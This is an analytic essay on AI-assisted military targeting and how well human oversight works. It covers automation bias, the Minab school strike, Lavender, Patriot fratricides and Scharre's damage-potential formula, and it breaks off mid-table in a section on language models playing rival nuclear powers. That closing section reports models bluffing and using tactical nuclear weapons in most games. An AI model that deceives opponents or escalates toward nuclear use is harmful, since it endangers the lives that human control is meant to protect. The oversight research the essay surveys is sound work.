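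A rise in civilian deaths after the introduction of Maven also doesn't show that Maven caused the rise. Deaths can rise because commanders order more strikes, the fighting moves into towns, or political leaders relax the rules on acceptable harm, and any of these can happen in the same months that the software is introduced. The number of known deaths can rise just because investigators get better at finding them.

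Secrecy makes it hard to compare strikes from before and after the military began using AI. Shabibi reports that the military had fielded many of these systems years before the public knew about them, so some strikes that looked like purely human decisions may have involved AI.

A more convincing study would compare units that received Maven at different times. For example, one unit might have received it six months before another that was fighting in similar conditions. If civilian deaths per strike changed only in the first unit during those months, the software would be a likely cause. The US military could do this study with its own records and let independent researchers check the results.

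The current evidence on Maven is reason to doubt that AI targeting has already made American strikes safer for civilians, but it doesn't show that AI has made them more dangerous.

### When fewer errors per strike mean more deaths

Total harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm from each, so even a perfect measurement of errors per strike is not enough to determine it. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a month and kills ten civilians. New software halves the deaths per strike, but it also finds targets so quickly that the army carries out 300 strikes a month. The army now kills 15 civilians a month, 50% more than before.

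In Barisha, for example, Shabibi says nobody had noticed the farm workers' vehicle until Maven found it. The software may therefore have added a decision about the vehicle, rather than improving or worsening one that people would have made without it.

Software that searches large areas can also be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. If a district has 10,000 vehicles, 50 of them military, software that flags 90% of the military vehicles and 1% of the civilian ones will flag 45 military vehicles and about 100 civilian ones. Roughly two out of three flagged vehicles would be civilian. A human analyst might have a much worse error rate per vehicle but wrongly flag fewer civilian vehicles in total, because the analyst might only have time to look at 200.

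People who favour more autonomy can reply that the extra strikes might prevent other harm. Small drones could replace artillery that might have killed more people in the same streets, or they could end the war sooner. A fair calculation would include both possibilities. But they depend on how commanders use the weapon, so tests of its accuracy cannot show whether either would happen. That would require evidence on what commanders did with the time and ammunition they saved.

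The two measures are useful for different decisions. A commander who has already decided to attack a particular radar should consider the expected harm from each available weapon. A government deciding whether to give its army thousands of new weapons should also consider how many more attacks those weapons will lead to.

The same problem is milder on the roads. Teoh and colleagues note that robotaxis could cancel out their safety benefit if they added enough traffic. Waymo answers that traffic would have to grow by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. That figure is too low. If a robotaxi has a fifth as many crashes per mile as a person, it would need to drive five miles for every human mile it replaced before crashes returned to their old level. Cheap rides and empty cars will probably add some traffic, but far less than that. Armies, however, might well launch five times as many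 strikes if each became cheap and easy, because they often want to hit far more targets than they can.

### Why results from the street may not carry over to war

Waymo's figures cover only the conditions in which it drives. It chooses the cities, maps the streets and takes cars off the road in some weather. None of the cities in its data gets much snow. Its engineers see the same situations repeatedly, such as someone stepping out from behind a parked car, and can improve the software each time. An army sends its weapons where the enemy is, often to places it has never been able to map up close, and most wars are too short to provide practice comparable to Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles.

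An error rate, such as a car's crash rate, is an average over the situations a system happens to meet, so it can change when those situations do. Suppose a target-recognition system makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 ordinary scenes, but almost always mistakes a bus with a certain pattern of tarpaulin on its roof for a missile launcher. If such buses are rare in testing, they barely affect the average. An enemy who discovers the weakness could put these tarpaulins on fifty buses to draw fire away from the real launchers. The same software would then have an error rate many times higher than it had in testing.

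This also violates the assumptions behind the 275-million-mile calculation, which works only if harmful events are independent and occur at a constant rate. When an enemy finds a trick that fools one weapon, it will fool every weapon with the same software, perhaps on the same day. The school-bus fault likewise affected a whole fleet, although nobody was exploiting it. Waymo could update its cars within weeks, but that may be impossible for weapons that jamming has cut off from their operators.

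Deception works on people too. Armies have used dummy tanks and false radio traffic for generations, and a person may be easier to fool than a machine with heat sensors and radar. But one pilot may attack a dummy tank that another recognizes as fake because it leaves no tracks. Copies of the same program will usually all attack it or all leave it alone, so their results vary more from one battle to the next, even if the machines make fewer mistakes on average.

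Liu and colleagues' tests of Autoware uncovered several dangerous situations they had not known about, which suggests a better kind of test. To test a weapon this way, an army could ask a separate team to build decoys, disguise vehicles and jam sensors, and then give the same scenes to trained human operators with the same equipment. The scenes should include civilians who look like fighters, and the testers should count attacks on these civilians separately from missed targets, because a weapon can reduce one kind of error by making more of the other.

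Such a test would directly compare people and machines, which the driving data cannot do for war. It would still cover only the tricks the testers had thought of, and the army would have to repeat it whenever the enemy found new ones.

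## Can a person who must approve catch the machine's mistakes?

A rule that a person must approve each action relies on that person to notice the machine's mistakes. Experiments over several decades have found that people reviewing a mostly reliable machine miss many of its errors, including some they would have caught without it, and part of this problem gets worse as the machine improves.

### Automation bias

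Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume that all is well when it gives no warning, despite contrary evidence. Much of the later research builds on *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), a paper by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. They gave 80 students a simulated flying task that included watching gauges and responding to abnormal readings. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced problems and recommended what to do. The gauges were always accurate, but the aid was sometimes wrong.

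When the aid failed to announce a problem, students who had it responded only 59% of the time, while students without it responded to the same problems 97% of the time. Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The students with the aid also made errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, they followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

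Experts make the same kind of mistake as students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

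### Rare errors and lost practice

People also find it hard to keep looking for something that rarely appears. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images, similar to X-rays of luggage, for tools. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of them. When only one image in a hundred contained a tool, they missed 30%. The volunteers had got used to answering "no" and gave up sooner, although the tools were no harder to see.

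If engineers cut a machine's error rate from 10% to 1%, the reviewer will have fewer errors to catch but will probably miss a larger share of them.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, usually the hardest, to the operator. The operator mostly watches but must take over when something unusual happens, with little recent practice, and may not know what the machine has been doing. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

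Recent evidence from medicine suggests that skill can fade within months. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

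The study doesn't prove that the AI caused the fall. The clinics did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been busier, and the patients examined without AI may have differed from earlier ones. But Bainbridge would have predicted this result, and a drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients.

### Tests on military tasks

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports the largest test of automation bias on a military question, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, described as more or less well tested, and could change their answer.

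Respondents who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. An army might therefore increase the bias with a short course that teaches officers what the software can do but not how it fails. Respondents also relied more on advice when the task was hard or they had little confidence in themselves. They were members of the public, though, so the results may not hold for trained officers who know their own system.

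Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested how a robot's advice affected people's decisions in a simulation about whether to kill. Volunteers saw a quick series of aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which it showed. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they decided whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with the volunteers, they reversed their answer in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

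The task was designed to leave people unsure, which makes advice from any source more attractive. But analysts who check targets in a war are often unsure too, and they have more reason than the volunteers did to think the machine has information they lack.

### Time and independent information

Suppose a targeting system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. If reviewers catch 30% of the errors, they stop 6 and approve the other 14. The review lowers the share of wrong targets from 2% of recommendations to about 1.4% of approvals. But a commander who says that a person checked every target may lead people to believe that almost none are wrong.

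Reviewers might catch more mistakes if they had more time for each case. One person can review 1,000 cases in about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each, but would need about 167 hours at ten minutes each. To finish in one eight-hour day at the slower pace, an army would need 21 reviewers, or it would have to attack fewer targets.

More time does not help a reviewer catch errors in the data, however, if they see only the data the machine used. Suppose 15 of the 20 errors come from outdated records, and the reviewer's screen shows those same records. Studying them longer would not reveal that they are out of date. The reviewer needs a different source, such as a recent satellite image or a phone directory.

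Armies can also focus review time on the records most likely to be wrong. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 records carry a warning that they are old, including all 15 outdated ones. Comparing each of the 100 with a new image for half an hour would take 50 hours. If reviewers caught 12 of those 15 errors and 30% of the other five errors, six or seven wrong targets would get through instead of 14.

### The strike on the school in Minab

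On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Iran war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had announced that it was closing because of the war, and parents had at most about half an hour to collect their children. A surviving teacher, cited by Airwars (2026), recalled standing in the schoolyard when the first missile hit at around 11:16 a.m. The second hit less than a minute later.

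By 2016 a fence separated the Minab school from the Revolutionary Guard naval base it had once been part of, and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The school also had a public website with photographs of its pupils, but American military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

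Several people or systems could have corrected the record before the war:

- An analyst reportedly questioned it as early as 2019, but the military kept revalidating the site as a target. Kaine (2026), a letter from Senator Tim Kaine to the defense secretary, asks why.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the record, had not made Iran's navy a priority, as The New York Times (2026) reported.
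- Intelligence officers are supposed to check the DIA's older data against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.
- A separate surveillance tool detected the changes at the site, but nobody transferred its findings to the target database.

The target-development platform also contained alerts that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed these alerts and approved the strikes, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of CNN's sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

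### What the Maven Smart System did

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven. Built by the American company Palantir, it combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. A former senior official explained in RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency typically produce the targets for American airstrikes, and that the second agency uses satellite imagery to build target databases in Maven. The New York Times reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

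EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings on Maven's part in the strike. Maven took in the outdated record and included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system had also cut the time needed to prepare a list of proposed targets from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes.

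This account comes from people involved in an internal review that the Pentagon had not published by late October, so outsiders can't check it. "Too much confidence" is a judgement by unnamed sources. Nobody has published how long anyone looked at the school's file, what was on their screen, or how many other recommendations they rejected.

Pentagon officials maintain that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on every strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Maven was a decision-support system with people in the loop, and no published account contradicts Petraeus or the officials.

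Automation bias plausibly explains part of what happened, but not all of it. If CNN's sources are right, the automated warnings were correct and commanders overrode them. The commanders seem to have accepted the machine's output when it helped them move quickly and ignored it when it would have slowed them down. Pressure for speed can produce both mistakes, and even a reviewer who was perfectly sceptical of machines would still face that pressure.

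The strike might also have happened without any AI. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list, and the CIA made a similar error about the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Maven may have changed the number of targets and the time available to question each one. It supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to an opinion article, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), which cites Reuters. If one in 1,000 of those strikes had relied on a similarly outdated record, there would have been 13 or 14 such mistakes.

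### The missing specialists

Civilian-harm specialists might have provided the independent check that the target list needed, but Bloomberg reported that they did not assess the school before the strike. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions that had reduced the team's role.

The US military adopted a plan in 2022 that called for deeper preparation before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed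 Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

Current and former officials told Allam that the old policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. Some had worked on the policies or lost their jobs, so they are not neutral. Still, a specialist could have found the error in Minab with a recent satellite image and a web search. It's much less clear that nine or even 40 people could have checked every target in a campaign of that size.

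The center has also scrapped its database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. According to officials who spoke to Turse, the center's staff are not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. The assistant may help a small staff read more reports, but it doesn't remove that restriction.

### How many people died

Published death counts differ, partly because people have repeated the same early figure in different ways:

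- Iranian state media gave a figure of 168. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* treats this as the total, while Cohen gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults.
- In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the total from 168 to 156. The new figure included 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and a six-month-old fetus.
- In September a United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them boys and girls.
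- By October Airwars had identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

The last two agree, and Airwars checked names against independent sources, so about 157 is currently the best-supported figure. An earlier UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people died, but did not present this as a final count.

### The investigations

The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. This rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. The finding is consistent with the reports about an outdated record and does not mean that anyone knew the building was a school.

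The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. AP quotes a UN statement that describes the crime as launching indiscriminate attacks, while EconoTimes describes it as directing an attack at a civilian object. The findings are not legally binding. The White House rejected them, and the State Department said it gave them no credibility.

The Pentagon's first inquiry pointed to American responsibility within days. Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. But more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings (AP, 2026).

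After a notable strike, the DIA usually examines all the relevant imagery and intelligence to determine what happened. CNN's sources said nobody had ordered this review by early July, but an American official said an independent inquiry was meant to replace it. The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April, and the official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

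Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that officials planned in October to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. The delay matters beyond assigning blame because Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what service members told investigators, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran may not have been able to learn from it.

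### The changes since

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a Bloomberg report that The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarised in September. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source information about civilian activity near targets and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

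Using open-source information is probably the most valuable of these changes, because sources like the school's website can contradict the military's own records. Stricter rules for refreshing targets should help too, if commanders can't bypass them as they reportedly bypassed the earlier alerts.

The new AI checks may catch outdated records that a tired analyst would miss, but they may also lead analysts to assume that somebody has verified any target without a flag. Skitka's students similarly missed about 41% of the problems that their aid failed to announce. Maven also can't correct the authoritative database, so if analysts reject a target but leave its record unchanged, the same error may reappear on a later list.

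Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). One proposed remedy is a "civilian stop rule", which would respond to credible evidence of grave civilian harm by suspending the system in similar missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approvals. The rule would not have saved the school, but it might prevent a later strike based on the same kind of record.

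### Israel's Lavender system

The best-known earlier case of hurried approval involved Lavender, a system that rated how likely Palestinians in Gaza were to belong to militant groups. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. The army had sampled Lavender's results and found errors in about 10% of cases.

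One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. This check did almost nothing to establish whether the person was a militant. It would catch the error if Lavender had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a male teacher or aid worker whose name or phone history was similar to a militant's.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. The officers' testimony is anonymous, and the military has not released records that would settle the matter.

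In both cases people reportedly approved recommendations quickly, but catching the mistakes would have required different checks. A newer photograph could have exposed the error in Minab. Checking Lavender's recommendations properly would have taken far more than 20 seconds and needed human sources, intercepted messages or long observation, because a photograph can't show whether a man belongs to an armed group.

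### Approving the actions of software agents

Millions of people now face a smaller version of this problem at work. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can edit files and run commands. By default it asks the user to approve many of these actions, but users can let it act without asking.

Anthropic found in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

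People seem to move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience. This may be sensible, because someone who clicks "yes" a hundred times an hour isn't really reviewing anything, and an experienced programmer knows which commands are worth reading. It could also be complacency. The study measured how often people interrupted the agent, not how many harmful actions they missed, and users who had a bad experience early on may have stopped using it before they could be counted as experienced.

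On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These stops direct the user's attention to a few decisions instead of hundreds, but this works only when the agent detects its own uncertainty. An agent that is confidently wrong won't stop, just as Maven would not have flagged a record if nothing in it suggested an error.

### What helps reviewers

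Reviewers do better if they reach their own judgement before they see the machine's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice that included explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own answer or making them wait. People followed bad advice less often with these designs, but liked them least, which suggests that busy staff would try to get around them. Holbrook's volunteers decided first and still gave way to the robot, so deciding first isn't enough by itself.

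Accountability can reduce mistakes, depending on what people are accountable for. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss problems the machine hadn't flagged or to follow its wrong advice. An officer whose superiors count approved targets per day has an incentive to approve more targets and check each one less carefully.

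The same researchers found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Adding a second person made no difference to either. Two reviewers who each catch 30% of errors would leave about 10 of the 20 wrong targets instead of 14 if they worked independently, but they often look at the same screen, and each may count on the other to be careful. The second reviewer should have different information and shouldn't know what the first decided.

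Organisations can also plant errors so that reviewers see them more often. Airport scanners insert images of fake weapons into pictures of real luggage, and the screener learns afterwards whether they missed one. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. A targeting staff could plant schools and clinics among its recommended targets, provided that the planted entries could never reach a weapon. It would then know how often its reviewers catch such errors, a figure no armed force has published.

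The obvious remedy for lost skill is practice without the machine. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after finding an increase in manual flying errors. Clinics could have doctors do some colonoscopies unaided and track how many growths they find. Target analysts could regularly build a file from imagery and other sources without Maven's recommendation, then compare the two.

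## Does machine speed put events beyond human control?

In Minab and Gaza, people reportedly approved targets in a hurry, but their commanders could have given them more time. Some machines, though, act too fast for anyone to review each action. A supervisor can only stop such a machine after it has gone wrong, so the harm depends on how much it does before being stopped.

### Harm before anyone can intervene

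Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, makes this the centre of the case against removing people from the loop. Paul Scharre helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons before joining CNAS. He assumes that the weapon works well and lawfully most of the time, and asks what happens when it fails. His argument comes down to a simple product:

*expected harm = chance of failure × harm per minute × minutes until someone stops it*

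Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. It is roughly the product of the last two terms.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows how large those terms can get. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software contained old code that should no longer have been running. In the first 45 minutes of trading, the software sent more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 small customer orders, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the software after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

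Before people can decide to switch off a faulty machine, they need time to notice the fault and understand it. The SEC, which regulates American financial markets, found that Knight Capital's system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators knew within seconds that something was wrong, but they needed two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open.

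Scharre compares four weapons that could all use the same sensor to find enemy radars. Two of them exist and two are hypothetical. If the sensor began to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars, the consequences would be very different:

| Weapon | Human decision | How long it can search | Wrong targets it could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person fires it at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | One per missile |
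| Harpy | A person chooses the area | More than 2.5 hours | One per weapon |
| Drone that asks for approval | A person approves each radar | Many hours | Probably one before the operator stops approving |
| Fully autonomous drone | A person chooses the area | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

A machine that fails less often can still be more dangerous if each failure does more harm. Suppose a drone that asks for approval fails on two missions in 1,000 and hits one wrong target each time. A fully autonomous drone fails on only one mission in 1,000 but fires all eight of its missiles at wrong targets, so it hits eight wrong targets per 1,000 missions on average, compared with two for the drone that asks for approval.

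The comparison depends on the operator noticing the first mistake. If the drone's camera shows a blurred shape and the operator trusts the software, the operator may approve all eight strikes, in which case requiring human approval makes no difference. Scharre acknowledges that human operators make mistakes too. He values human operators mainly as a fail-safe that limits the damage, and thinks it very unlikely that thousands of people would all make the same mistake at once, as copies of one program could.

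### Trading halts and the flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. The official report blamed a program that sold a large holding within 20 minutes, a sale that would normally have taken hours. Fast trading programs at other firms reacted to the sale and to one another, which drove prices down further. Some researchers have disputed this account, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market that day. Several causes probably combined, and Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

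An automatic five-second pause in trading helped to stop the fall in prices. The Chicago exchange that traded the main stock-index futures contract had a mechanism that halted trading when orders threatened to move the price too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. Five seconds is too short for people to work out what has happened, but the pause interrupted the loop between the programs and gave other buyers a chance to place orders.

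Regulators then introduced similar pauses for individual shares, known as circuit breakers. They limit how far a price can fall before trading stops, which reduces the harm without requiring anyone to predict the fault. Sudden falls still happen. Scharre notes that a handful of breakers were triggered on an average day, and more than 1,000 on one day in August 2015.

A circuit breaker works because an exchange can impose it on every trader at once, but no one can impose a pause on two opposing armies. If one side pauses its weapons, the other can attack during the pause, so each has a reason to keep going even if both would prefer to stop. Scharre concludes that armed forces will have to build their own fail-safes. They could limit how many shots a weapon may fire before it needs new permission, or make it return to base when it loses contact. Either limit would work without the enemy's agreement,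 but it would put a force at the greatest disadvantage against an enemy that had no such limits.

### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system whose computers classify objects on its radar and guide missiles to intercept them. In semi-automatic mode it waits for an operator's approval before firing, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

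The first aircraft was a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, apparently flying straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found several reasons for the mistake:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. They were so broad that an aircraft descending to land could meet them.
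- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered a coded radio signal to show that it was friendly, had failed. The crew probably had no warning of this.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the other aircraft in the area.

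The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official American account, reports that the crew followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

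A person can make a good decision in less than a minute if the information is clear. Scharre describes an American crew steering a bomb towards a suspected Serbian radar in 1999. The picture from the bomb's camera became clear 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer decided to steer the bomb into an empty field. The Patriot crew had far more time, but the symbol they were looking at was wrong.

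After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to add a human check. They left Patriot in automatic mode but kept its launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until someone readied them. On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), an officer ordered the launchers readied, intending only to prepare. The officer had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired at once and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

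John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, blames the Army for naively trusting the system's automation and not preparing its crews to supervise it. The extra check failed because the officer thought another step remained before firing, but the check was the last one.

Official accounts differ on the exact mistake. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the military concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Scharre suggests that Patriot may have fired at the false track and that its missile then locked on to a jet that happened to be nearby.

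The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, noted that Patriot rarely encountered a real enemy. In the 30 days the panel studied, coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the system had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks.

The panel's main recommendations were to:

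- repair the identification system, whose poor performance the military already knew about from training exercises
- set up safe corridors for returning aircraft
- share more information between air defence systems
- give operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions, with better software, displays and training to support them

Only the last of these concerns the human role directly. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado without giving the Patriot crew any more time. But human commanders did stop the failures from spreading by changing how they used Patriot after each shooting. Scharre argues that a version nobody could observe or halt might have kept destroying friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

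### Escalation between opposing machines

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two online booksellers were each asking more than $1 million for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each rule was sensible alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a round. The book reached more than $23 million before someone stepped in.

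Opposing weapons could interact in a similar way. One country's patrol drone might point its targeting radar at any aircraft that comes within 20 kilometres, while another country's drone fires at any aircraft that points a targeting radar at it. Both governments may consider their rule defensive and may have tested it thoroughly. If the drones met, shooting would start within seconds. Neither government could have found the problem by testing its own drone, and neither would tell a rival the rules its drone follows.

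Scharre is particularly worried about patrols before a war has begun. A commander who launches a Harpy has already decided to use force, because the Harpy can't come back. A reusable drone, however, can patrol a disputed area for weeks without firing. If it is armed and fully autonomous, the government has in effect let it decide whether to start the fighting. The drone might correctly identify an enemy radar and destroy it while its own government was trying to reduce tensions. Better target recognition would not prevent this, because the drone would have hit the right kind of target.

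The loser of such an exchange would not know whether it was an accident. Its leaders might have to choose between waiting, which could expose them to a second strike, and retaliating for an attack nobody ordered. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* adds that small or low-flying autonomous weapons could make surprise attacks easier. If a government thinks such weapons threaten its nuclear forces or the systems that control them, even a conventional attack could create nuclear danger.

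No war is known to have started this way, so the evidence comes from analogies and exercises. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reported in 2020 that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in a wargame they ran. This shows that such escalation can happen among people playing governments, but one game can't show how likely it is. Real governments may also be more cautious than players.

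### Petrov and the nuclear pledges

Scharre's formula is least helpful for nuclear weapons, because nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch. Most of the harm will follow no matter how quickly people discover that a launch was a mistake. Safety therefore depends almost entirely on preventing the first wrong launch.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He reasoned that a real American first strike would involve more than five missiles and that the new system had probably made an error, so he reported a malfunction. The system's satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

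Petrov used his knowledge of how a country would start a nuclear war, which was not built into the warning system. A program that passed on every alarm meeting its criteria would have reported an attack. But Petrov did not control any missiles, and no one knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. They might have waited for confirmation from radar. The incident is good evidence that a person can catch an error the designers did not foresee, but it doesn't show how often another officer would have made the same choice.

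In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no legal force, so later governments can choose whether to honour it. It also set up no inspections and did not define "control". Still, a government that has publicly supported the principle may find it harder to justify an automatic launch system.

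The statement also covers only the final decision. A president could personally order a launch after software had detected the attack, judged it genuine and recommended a response, all within a few minutes. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision. This broader wording better reflects the lesson of 1983, when a person caught the error at the warning stage.

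### Simulated crises between language models

Governments are already exploring language models as advisers in crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash behave when they act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games.

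Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so a model could bluff. Its options ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to full nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that made the action more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

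At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for battlefield use, in 95% of the games. The results for each model, counting both sides when it played itself, were:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
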